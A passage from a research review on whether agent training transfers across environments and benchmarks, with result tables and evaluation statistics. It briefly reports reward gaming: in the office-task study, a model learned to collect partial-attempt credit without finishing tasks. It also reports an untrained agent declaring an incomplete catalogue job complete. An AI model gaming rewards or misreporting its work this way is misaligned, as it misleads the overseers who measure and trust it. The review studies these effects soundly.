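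The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and there are reasons to expect better transfer in larger models. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that stronger models learned useful procedures from worked examples, while weaker ones copied the examples' wordiness. In Huan and colleagues' survey, the 7-billion-parameter version of the S1.1 model had an index of −166 on non-reasoning tasks, compared with −37 for the 32-billion version. Which domains help which may depend less on size, since Cheng, Hao and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in their 7- and 32-billion-parameter models.

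Other findings probably don't apply to the leading models. These models can already format an answer, so they can't repeat the large gains that base models made from near zero. Gemma, which could already follow instructions, may be a better guide to them than Qwen, and it gained little. Forgetting may also matter less at the leading companies because they train on many domains at once. That mixture makes it hard to trace an improvement in their models to any one domain. Claude models tend to do better at software than at mathematics, which suggests that the choice of training data still matters at the largest scale.

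## Does training agents in one environment help in others?

A model that trains on competition problems practices writing a single answer. Finding out whether practice at acting carries over takes a different experiment. A researcher trains a separate copy of one model in each of several environments, then tests every copy in all of them. With the three jobs from earlier, one copy would practice on code repositories, one on Lean proofs and one on booking sites, while a fourth stayed unchanged. The scores fill a grid with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment, and each cell gives

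transfer from i to j = score in j after training in i − score in j before training

When i and j are the same environment, the cell measures ordinary learning. The other cells, 20 in a grid of five environments, measure transfer. A full grid is more trustworthy than one impressive pairing because it includes the pairings where transfer failed.

### Two grids with opposite results

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B in the ALFWorld household, the WebShop store and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They ran each experiment three times. The average success rates were:

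| Trained on | Household | Shopping | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| Household | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| Shopping | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Training on household tasks raised performance on those tasks by 47 points but cut the success rate on shopping tasks by more than half. A second set of experiments started from another version of the model and added the SciWorld laboratory environment. In that set, performance fell in all 12 cases where the agent was trained in one environment and tested in another. Across both sets, it fell in 16 of 18 such cases.

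The drop in shopping may be less serious than it looks. Llama-3.1-8B could hardly shop at all at first, so Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning in the shopping environment to reach 34.4%. Household training then wiped out much of this newly learned skill, but an older skill might have survived better.

The second grid supports this suspicion. Its starting model had already been trained to imitate trajectories from the shopping, household and laboratory environments. Sokoban training then lowered its shopping score only from 38.3% to 34.0%, whereas in the first grid the score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But the imitation stage left out Sokoban, and the model became more likely to lose that skill. Shopping training lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% in the second grid, but made almost no difference in the first.

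Xi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with Qwen2.5-7B and five environments: the shop, the household, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (a crafting game) and BabyAI (moving around a simple grid world).

| Trained on | Shopping | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shopping | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
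| Search | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

These agents mostly learned how to work in the particular environment they were trained in. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 cases where an agent was trained in one environment and tested in another, but the average change across all 20 was a gain of only 3.4 points. Training on shopping tasks raised the score on those tasks by 57.9 points and scores in the other environments by an average of 4.8. When Xi and colleagues trained the same model on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard shopping tasks rose by 60.1 points.

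Both studies tested how training on household tasks affects shopping scores, but Llama's score fell by 19.2 points and Qwen's rose by 5.7. The studies used different models, and only Llama had just been trained in the shop. They may also have scored shopping differently, since Xi and colleagues' version of the shop gives partial credit. A single result for this pair of environments is therefore weak evidence about how household training affects shopping in general.

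### What the researchers blame

Xi and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the environments' interfaces. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the 7-billion-parameter model seems to have learned to rely on that list. In the shopping environment, it failed to use valid actions properly, and its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. But the same BabyAI training raised the shopping score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.3 to 28.4, so training with a list of actions doesn't always lower shopping scores.

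The improvement in shopping after training on search is easier to explain, because searching for key details helps with both tasks. Before training, the agent pasted the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar and got irrelevant products. After training on search, it entered only the key details and picked the right item from the results.

Some environments are hard to transfer to. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent new to the environment no clue about what went wrong. Three of the five drops in the table occurred when agents trained on shopping, search or household tasks were tested on household tasks or search questions. Both of these test environments check actions strictly and give little feedback.

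Liu and colleagues looked instead for properties that make an environment good to train *in*. They measured the average length of its observations, which they call state information richness, and the average number of steps in an attempt, as a sign of how much planning it needs. In their second grid, the order was:

| Trained on | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Average change elsewhere |
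|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| Shopping | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| Household | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

Training in the two environments that combine long observations with long attempts did the least damage to performance in other environments. Realism didn't seem to matter. Agents trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, kept more of their laboratory skill than agents trained on household tasks, which are much more like laboratory work.

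Liu and colleagues acknowledge that four environments are very few for finding a pattern. The step count is also a doubtful measure of planning, because they counted every failed attempt as 50 steps. It ranks the environments in exactly the same order as the starting model's failure rate, so it may mostly reflect difficulty. But they ruled out another explanation, that the laboratory and Sokoban did less damage only because the agents had learned less there. Sokoban agents trained for twice as long gained 68 points at Sokoban and still ranked ahead of the shopping and household agents elsewhere.

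### Adding distractions and keeping the reasoning

To test richness directly, Liu and colleagues changed the observations but not the tasks. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall or a monitor showing a random shopping page, so the agent had to pick out the relevant information.

Adding distractions to training raised 11 of the 15 transfer scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. The average improvement was about 2.8 points. After household training, the shopping score was 23.8% with distractions and 15.2% without them. However, only one of the 15 scores was higher than the starting model's. The distractions made the agents forget less, but there is little sign that they helped the agents transfer skills from one environment to another.

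Removing step-by-step reasoning did much more harm. In the first grid, agents trained without it did slightly better on household tasks, scoring 77.0% instead of 73.0%, but their shopping score fell to 0.8%. Across both grids, the agents that reasoned did better in 13 of 17 comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents trained without reasoning learn shortcuts that work in only one environment. However, these agents also had to act without reasoning in the tests, so some of the loss may come from the test conditions rather than from what they learned.

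### Training in several environments

Another way to get an agent that works in several environments is to train it in each of them. When Xi and colleagues also trained the shopping agent in the crafting game, it scored 82.5 there, slightly more than an agent trained only on crafting, and its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them together.

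The result for all five environments concerns learning and forgetting, not transfer, because no environment was held out for testing. The results for pairs of environments do provide some evidence about transfer, and they show that a poorly chosen second environment can reduce the benefit of the first. The agent scored 38.3 in the shop after crafting practice, but only 23.0 after crafting and then grid-world practice. Order also mattered, as agents that trained in the grid world before the search environment scored 15.6 points higher in the crafting game than agents that trained in the opposite order.

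*Agent Data Protocol* (2025) makes a comparison closer to real work. It converts many existing datasets, including coding and browsing trajectories, into one format for supervised fine-tuning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the mixture fixed 40.3% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 40.2% when trained on a coding dataset alone. The wider mixture therefore didn't reduce coding performance, but it doesn't seem to have improved it either.

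Results from a much larger model give some evidence that training in a wide range of environments helps agents use unfamiliar tools. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had an agent build 1,827 small environments, each with its own data, tools and checking program. One task is to plan a three-day trip in which an expensive hotel lowers the limit on restaurant spending. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved the model on τ²-Bench and two other tests of tool use, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. An experimental version trained with reinforcement learning only on code and search tasks showed no such improvement.

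This gives some reason to doubt that coding practice produces a good general agent. But the experimental version differed in other ways besides its tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on a wider range of them.

### From office work to bug fixing

Two studies by researchers at Surge AI report wider transfer than appears in the small grids. Surge AI sells tasks for training agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that these tasks teach general skills.

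In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, file systems and browsers. None of the tasks was in software engineering. They first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning.

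| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New office tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on Toolathlon is the least surprising, because the training tasks reused some of its tools. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is more interesting, because the agent solved about 42 more of the 731 bug reports and feature requests after training that contained no repositories.

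The gains may not come entirely from the office tasks. The trained model may have picked up Kimi K2.6's working habits from the trajectories, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the imitation stage from those of the reinforcement learning. The training also rewarded effort. An attempt that met fewer than half of its criteria could still receive up to 0.40 for calling tools, trying several of them and ending normally. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may solve more tasks partly because it gives up less often, but they didn't test a version without the effort reward. They also ran the full experiment only once.

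The model's performance got worse after a second and third pass through the same 363 tasks, which suggests that new tasks would have helped more than repetition.

Mercor, another company that sells training data, reports a similar pattern in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026). After GLM-4.7 was trained on agent tasks from law, consulting and corporate finance, its Toolathlon score rose from 26.5% to 34.6%. On GDPval, the share of its work that judges rated as good as or better than a professional's rose from 55.0% to 62.7%. Its scores on general knowledge and science tests stayed flat.

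The model also improved on medical questions, though none of its training was medical, and got slightly worse in finance, which the training did cover. These results are hard to explain if the model mainly learned facts about its training subjects. In one medical answer, the trained and untrained versions both chose the right categories of test, but only the trained version kept the clinical details, such as the need for biopsies during a colonoscopy.

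### From coding tasks to other coding tasks

The second Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, covered only coding. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. They used no imitation stage and trained on each task about once.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
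| DeepSWE (new features) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (whole systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

All six scores rose, although some of the gains come from very few tasks (on SWE-Marathon, the model went from solving one of 20 tasks to solving five). Two of the benchmarks used harnesses that the model hadn't trained in. SWE-Marathon's tasks involve building complete systems, which can take an agent hours, and no training task was that long.

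These benchmarks are still similar to the training tasks. All six involve writing code or working in a terminal, and four used a harness much like the training one. The study shows that coding practice can carry over to unfamiliar and longer coding jobs, but its benchmarks don't measure whether the model improved at web tasks such as booking flights.

### Why partial credit helps with hard tasks

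Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's reward for a repository task has two parts. The model earns a share of the credit for each new requirement it meets, but it gets nothing if it breaks something that used to work:

reward = (1 if every existing test still passes, otherwise 0) × (new checks passed / all new checks)

Suppose the calendar job has 12 new checks. A fix that passes three of them scores 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks an old feature scores 0, so the model can't earn points for new behavior if it breaks what already worked.

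The usual alternative gives 1 for a complete success and 0 for anything else. But, as explained earlier, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. When each of eight attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance of such a silent group is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

For q = 0.1 this is about 43%, and for q = 0.05 it is about 66%. The hardest tasks are therefore the most likely to produce no learning, even though an agent could learn the most from them.

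With partial credit, the model can learn from a group in which every attempt fails. If two of the eight attempts pass nine checks and the other six pass three, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.217. The better attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. These values would be the same if two attempts had succeeded outright, because the method scores each attempt only relative to the others in its group.

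The argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't measure how much partial credit contributed. Measuring this would require training a second copy of the model on the same tasks with an all-or-nothing reward.

### What seems to carry over

Coding agents often fail tasks they have nearly completed. Before training, Kimi K2.7 Code failed 83 of the DeepSWE tasks in the researchers' own run, but the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. The failed attempts usually addressed the right task and included most of the necessary code.

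Mehta, Ritchie and Chen then read pairs of attempts at tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. One task's specification had 20 requirements. The untrained model put two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model followed the specification and passed them all.

Other pairs differ in how the model checked its work. One task was to write a program that decompresses files, with no existing decompressor to compare it with. The trained model first wrote a *compressor*, used it to make test files, and checked that its decompressor recovered the originals. On another task, the untrained model wrongly assumed that a two-dimensional physics problem was one-dimensional, then tested its program against data built on the same assumption, so the test could not have exposed the mistake.

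The median DeepSWE attempt also fell from 150 steps to 98 after training, so the model didn't succeed simply by working longer.

The office-trained model changed in similar ways. Before training, it produced a partial catalogue of 44 books in an office task, reread its own file and declared the job complete. After training, it compared two views of the source workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before continuing. It made a similar check in a code repository, where it searched for old code that still called a function it had moved.

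Counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks support these examples:

| | Before office training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that included a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Retrieved text the agent had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that the training made the model more reliable at using knowledge it already had from pretraining. This fits the evidence, since the model is very unlikely to have learned how particular repositories work from 363 office tasks.

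The counts are stronger evidence than the pairs. Researchers who read only tasks that went from failure to success will find good habits in the later attempts, and may miss tasks where the same habits made no difference or did harm. Even the counts don't prove that running more tests caused the extra successes. Researchers could check this more strictly by telling the untrained model to run formal tests and comparing its score with the trained model's.

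### What a practice task needs to share with the real one

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, divided coding work into parts to find out which ones transfer. They observed that about 70% of a coding agent's actions are reasoning, exploring the repository or editing files, none of which requires a working installation of the software. They built four cheap practice tasks around these actions. In one, the agent reads a short description of a function, finds that function among thousands and writes a comment there.

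The last row shows the results of fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,400 trajectories from these tasks. The three rows above it show the results of training on datasets that contain only bug fixing.

| Trained on | Fixing bugs | Writing tests | Building a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
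| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Training on two of the three bug-fixing datasets made the model worse at writing tests, so negative transfer can happen even within one repository. The Hybrid-Gym model was not trained on any of the three tasks but improved at all of them.

Xie and colleagues then changed one feature of the practice tasks at a time, using 50 of the easier bug reports as the test:

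- When the agent gave its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file, the benefit for bug fixing collapsed.
- Short programming exercises didn't help, even inside a dummy repository, because the agent had nothing to explore.
- Longer trajectories taught more than the same number of short ones.
- Practice on the same repositories as the test gave no advantage, while practice on a wider variety of repositories did.

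One failure came from the format of the training data rather than the tasks. Training on successful trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini made the student model worse, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its tool call in separate turns, and the student learned to reason without ever calling a tool. After the researchers joined those turns, training on the same trajectories helped.

A change like that can also make transfer appear or disappear depending on the harness. *CoTrace* (2026) trained terminal agents and adapted their harnesses at the same time, then tested them on bug fixing in SWE-bench Lite:

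| Harness | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 34.7% | 24.7% | 36.7% |
| The one adopted for each model | 37.3% | 35.0% | 41.0% |

Fine-tuning on terminal work seems to have lowered the model's bug-fixing score by 10 points in mini-swe-agent, but by 2.3 points with the adopted harnesses. Many of the fine-tuned model's failures in mini-swe-agent were runs that ended without any patch, and these fell from 155 to 64 when it moved to its own harness. If a grid is filled in using a single unfamiliar harness, such failures could easily be mistaken for lost coding ability.

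### Why the small and large studies may differ

Model size may explain part of this difference, but not all of it. A trillion-parameter model already knows a lot about software, so practice can teach it to use that knowledge more carefully. An 8-billion-parameter model that can barely complete shopping tasks has to learn the shopping environment itself, which helps little with kitchen tasks. But most scores rose in Xi and colleagues' grid of small models, while DeepSeek's code and search training didn't improve a very large model's general tool use.

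The variety of training tasks probably also affects transfer. ALFWorld and WebShop generate many tasks from a few templates, so an agent can do very well by learning the templates. Surge AI's office tasks cover 27 categories, and its coding tasks have long lists of separate requirements that reward careful work.

The two kinds of study also differ in how similar their training and test environments are. Moving from a household game to a shop changes the actions, the observations and the goal, while much less changes between one set of repositories and another. The office study is the main exception, and its gains in coding were smaller than its gain on new office tasks.

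Two other differences are reasons for caution about the larger studies. They trained only a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged, which limits forgetting regardless of the task. Also, a company that sells tasks has little reason to publish a run in which nothing transferred, whereas a grid reports every combination, including those that failed.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Training a small model on the 363 office tasks, or a very large one in ALFWorld, would be a good start.

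### Directions that remain untested

These experiments and the earlier ones with single answers cover coding, mathematics and web work very unevenly:

| Trained on | Tested on coding | Tested on mathematics | Tested on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mostly gains, with some losses | Gains, but only on single-answer problems | Hardly tested |
| Mathematics | Mixed results on single-answer problems | Gains | Small gains in a simulated shop |
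| Web | Only as part of a mixture | Not tested | Gains on unfamiliar sites |

The gains within web work come from imitation. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic trajectories for tasks like those in WebArena. The model's success rate rose by 18.2 percentage points on the simpler tasks in WorkArena, which use office software that was not in the training. This resembles the coding results, in which a skill carried over to new examples of the same kind of work.

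*SkyRL-Agent* (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained on software tasks with the same model before that training, on benchmarks including WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites. This is little evidence of how often training on coding helps with web tasks, because it covers only one model and one set of sites.

Mathematics agents have had even less attention. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model as an agent on mathematics alone. The model's score on GPQA's science questions rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, but its score on BFCL, which tests tool calling, didn't improve. The training therefore improved its reasoning about an unfamiliar subject but not its use of unfamiliar functions, which an agent would need to book a flight.

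None of these studies trains an agent to write Lean proofs and then tests it on bug fixing or web tasks, or trains an agent on web tasks and then tests it on proofs. Lean would be particularly useful to start with because an agent can't earn reward there by sounding convincing. If Lean training then made an agent more careful when making bookings on websites, a habit of checking its work would be a more likely cause than skill at persuading graders.

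## Testing whether an apparent transfer is real

Surge AI's coding study reported gains on all six of its outside benchmarks, but a score can rise after training for reasons other than a transferred skill. A reader can check some of these reasons from the published scores, but checking others requires new runs of the agent or a new training run. The coding study is a good example because it published its pass counts.

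### Sampling error

On SWE-Bench Pro, the model solved 439 of 731 tasks before training and 474 after it, a rise from 60.1% to 64.8%. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.601 × 0.399 / 731 + 0.648 × 0.352 / 731) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The gain is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Mehta and colleagues give a 95% interval from −0.2 to 9.7 points.

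The much larger rise on SWE-Marathon, from 5% to 25%, is an increase from one solved task out of 20 to five. If training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time (two-sided p = 0.18 on Fisher's exact test). Mehta and colleagues used Boschloo's test, which is more sensitive and gives a p-value of 0.089.

The standard error formula fails on benchmarks this small. For one success in 20, it gives a 95% interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, and for the untrained model's 0 out of 66 on Terminal-Bench 4, an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The Wilson intervals are 0.9% to 23.6% for the first result and 0% to 5.5% for the second.

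Testing many benchmarks also makes false alarms more likely. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. It rises to 64% for the 20 transfer cells in a grid of five environments. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. None of the coding study's six headline gains meets the corrected threshold of 0.8%, though Terminal-Bench 3 comes close, with a p-value of 1.0%.

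### Pairing by task and pooling benchmarks

Both versions of the model attempted the same 731 tasks, and they probably found many of the same ones easy or hard. A paired test uses this. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

For pass-or-fail tasks, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where the two models disagree:

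z = (tasks gained − tasks lost) / √(tasks gained + tasks lost)

On SWE-Bench Pro the numerator is 35, so the gain is significant if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 319 tasks. If their results were independent, they would disagree on about 344, and two versions of one model should agree more often than that. Mehta and colleagues didn't publish the number of disagreements. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of one model alone. The standard error for one model here is 1.8 points, which would put the gain at about 2.6 standard errors.

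Related tasks, by contrast, make a measured gain less certain. SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks come from only 11 repositories, so a model that handles one repository well may gain on many tasks at once. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Pooling combines weak results from several benchmarks. If training did nothing, about half of all the passes on each benchmark should belong to the trained model:

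| | Passes after training | Expected with no effect | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 474 | 456.5 | 17.5 |
| DeepSWE | 49 | 42 | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73 | 66.5 | 6.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The total excess is 35.5 passes, with a standard error of about 10.5. That puts it 3.4 standard errors above zero, with a p-value of about 0.0007. Terminal-Bench 3 is left out because version 4 reuses most of its tasks, and including both would count those tasks twice. Mehta and colleagues estimate the pooled gain at 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0.

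The pooled result is good evidence that this model got better at coding and terminal work overall. It doesn't establish a gain on each benchmark, and half of the excess comes from SWE-Bench Pro. A study that pooled five coding benchmarks with one web benchmark could get an equally small p-value even if nothing transferred to web tasks.

### Repeated attempts

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs still varied at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's word choices. In one case, two such runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

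To detect a true difference Δ with 80% probability, when scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs. With their median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes nine runs and a 1-point difference takes 36.

The problem is worse on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28–44% of the time.

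Repeating the same tasks reduces only part of the uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. Claims about transfer nearly always concern the second. Rerunning the same 20 tasks a thousand times would measure the first precisely but provide little evidence about performance on a twenty-first task.

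### Variation between training runs

All of these tests concern one trained copy of the model. Training again on the same data would produce a different copy, and we can't tell how different from a single run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had attributed to better data or a better recipe. In the lowest-scoring run, the model skipped the requested answer format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

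Other studies found less variation. Three reinforcement learning runs in *MLToolBench* (2026) had a standard deviation of 1.0 point on tasks like those in training. All three started from the same fine-tuned model, so this figure excludes variation from fine-tuning. *DAGent* (2026) reports variation of less than 1.6 points for research agents. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents managed the training, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one on code reached 6.9.

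For the SWE-Bench Pro result, combining the paired standard error of 1.8 points with a training-run standard deviation of 1.5 points gives √(1.8² + 1.5²), or about 2.3 points, which reduces the gain from 2.6 standard errors to about 2. With a training-run standard deviation of 4.4 points, the gain is only 1 standard error. The trained copy may well be better than the original, but it is unclear whether the same recipe would work again.

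By the formula above, with σ = 4.4, detecting a 4.8-point difference between two recipes takes about 14 training runs of each. Comparing one recipe with an untrained model takes about half as many runs of that recipe, because the untrained weights don't vary. Few groups can afford either for a trillion-parameter model. But Mehta and colleagues fixed the final checkpoint in advance and tuned no settings on the benchmarks, so they didn't pick whichever of several copies happened to score highest.

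### The baseline

The untrained model scored 31.0% on DeepSWE's public leaderboard and 26.5% when Mehta and colleagues ran it in the same harness. The trained model scored 43.4%, a gain of 12.4 points over the leaderboard score (p = 0.055) or 16.8 points over their own run (p = 0.008). The two baselines differ by only five tasks out of 113, which could easily be chance. Mehta and colleagues made the cautious choice of using the higher baseline in their headline result.

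On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they did not run the baseline themselves. Its score of 67.4% is an average of three runs by Artificial Analysis, while the trained model ran once on Surge AI's machines. The difference in machines could affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model in the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. Setup differences are unlikely to fully explain a 14.6-point gain, and the pooled result remains significant (p = 0.02) without the two benchmarks that use public baselines.

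Sampling settings can even reverse the apparent effect of training. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and a version of it trained for coding, called DeepSWE-Preview (which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark). In the harness used for that training, the average scores were:

| | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 34.4% | 19.2% |
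| Apparent effect of training | +10.5 points | −3.1 points |

Readers should also check which runs were included in the score. On Terminal-Bench 3, eight of the trained model's 74 runs crashed because of problems with the harness, and Mehta and colleagues excluded them. Counting them as failures lowers the gain from 10.7 to 9.4 points.

### Prior exposure

A gain may also come from contamination, where the training data includes benchmark tasks. Mehta and colleagues searched for such tasks and found none, but a search can miss a reworded task. Release dates are stronger evidence. DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon all came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks.

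The gains were larger on the newer benchmarks, whereas leaked tasks should produce larger gains on the older ones. On the two older sets, the trained model solved 48 more of 820 tasks, a pooled gain of 5.9 points. On the three independent newer sets, it solved 23 more of 199, a pooled gain of 11.6 points that is significant by itself (p = 0.004). The newer tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that novelty made the gains larger, but it makes leakage from the training tasks an unlikely cause.

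The dates don't rule out the possibility that the original model saw the test tasks during pretraining. Both versions share that exposure, so it can't directly cause a gain, but further training might make the model better at recalling what it saw. Ruling this out requires tasks published after the original model's pretraining data ends.

### Shared tools and graders

In Surge AI's office study, Mehta and colleagues treat their test on 40 new office tasks only as a check that training worked, because those tasks share tools, templates and grading style with the training tasks. A model that exploits a quirk in any of these will improve on both sets. Something like this happened during development, when an early reward gave credit for partial attempts and the model learned to earn that credit instead of finishing the task.

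The flight-delay experiment measured a similar problem. The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the results on a million other flights from the same year that no agent had seen. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code.

A test of transfer therefore needs different tools and a different grader as well as new tasks. The coding study used unfamiliar harnesses only for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, which provide its weakest comparisons because Terminal-Bench 2.1 has a borrowed baseline and SWE-Marathon has few tasks. Running both versions of the model in an unfamiliar harness on SWE-Bench Pro would be a better test.

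### Effort

Training may teach a model to keep working for longer, which raises its score without making it more skilled. Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks before training and 45% afterwards, but now uses twice as many tokens. If the original agent could use those extra tokens for a second attempt, and could tell which attempt had worked, it would solve up to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If it reached 51%, doubling the budget would have helped more than the training did. Only a comparison at equal token budgets can show how close the original agent would come to 51%.

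The coding study does fairly well on this check. The trained model's median number of steps fell on DeepSWE, as noted earlier, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. But fewer steps don't guarantee fewer tokens, because each step can contain more reasoning, and Mehta and colleagues don't report token counts. The check matters more for the office study, because its reward gave credit for tool calls in weak attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of retrieval calls fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.9, so the office-trained model wasn't looking things up more often.

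Cost is a useful third measure but a poor substitute for the other two. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run in one harness and $1.86 in another, mostly because the first harness let the provider reuse stored input.

### Floors and ceilings

A rise from 50% to 61.5% and one from 5% to 16.5% are both gains of 11.5 points. In log-odds, the scale that item response theory uses for ability, they are quite different:

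ln(0.615 / 0.385) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.47

ln(0.165 / 0.835) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 1.32

The first training run multiplied the odds of success by 1.6 and the second by 3.8. Percentage points are the right unit for estimating how many more tasks the agent will finish, but log-odds are better for comparing changes in ability if success on the tasks depends mainly on ability.

That condition often fails when scores are near zero. In the office study, Toolathlon's shopping score rose from 50.0% to 61.5%, while its office score rose from 0% to 16.5%. Mehta and colleagues warn that a model starting from zero can gain just by beginning and finishing tasks, which their reward encouraged, so the shopping result is better evidence of skill. The log-odds of 0% are also infinite. Analysts usually add a fraction of a task to both the passes and the failures, but the measured gain then depends on the fraction.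 For Terminal-Bench 4's rise from 0 to 5 of 66, adding half a task gives a log-odds gain of 2.5, and adding a tenth gives 4.0.

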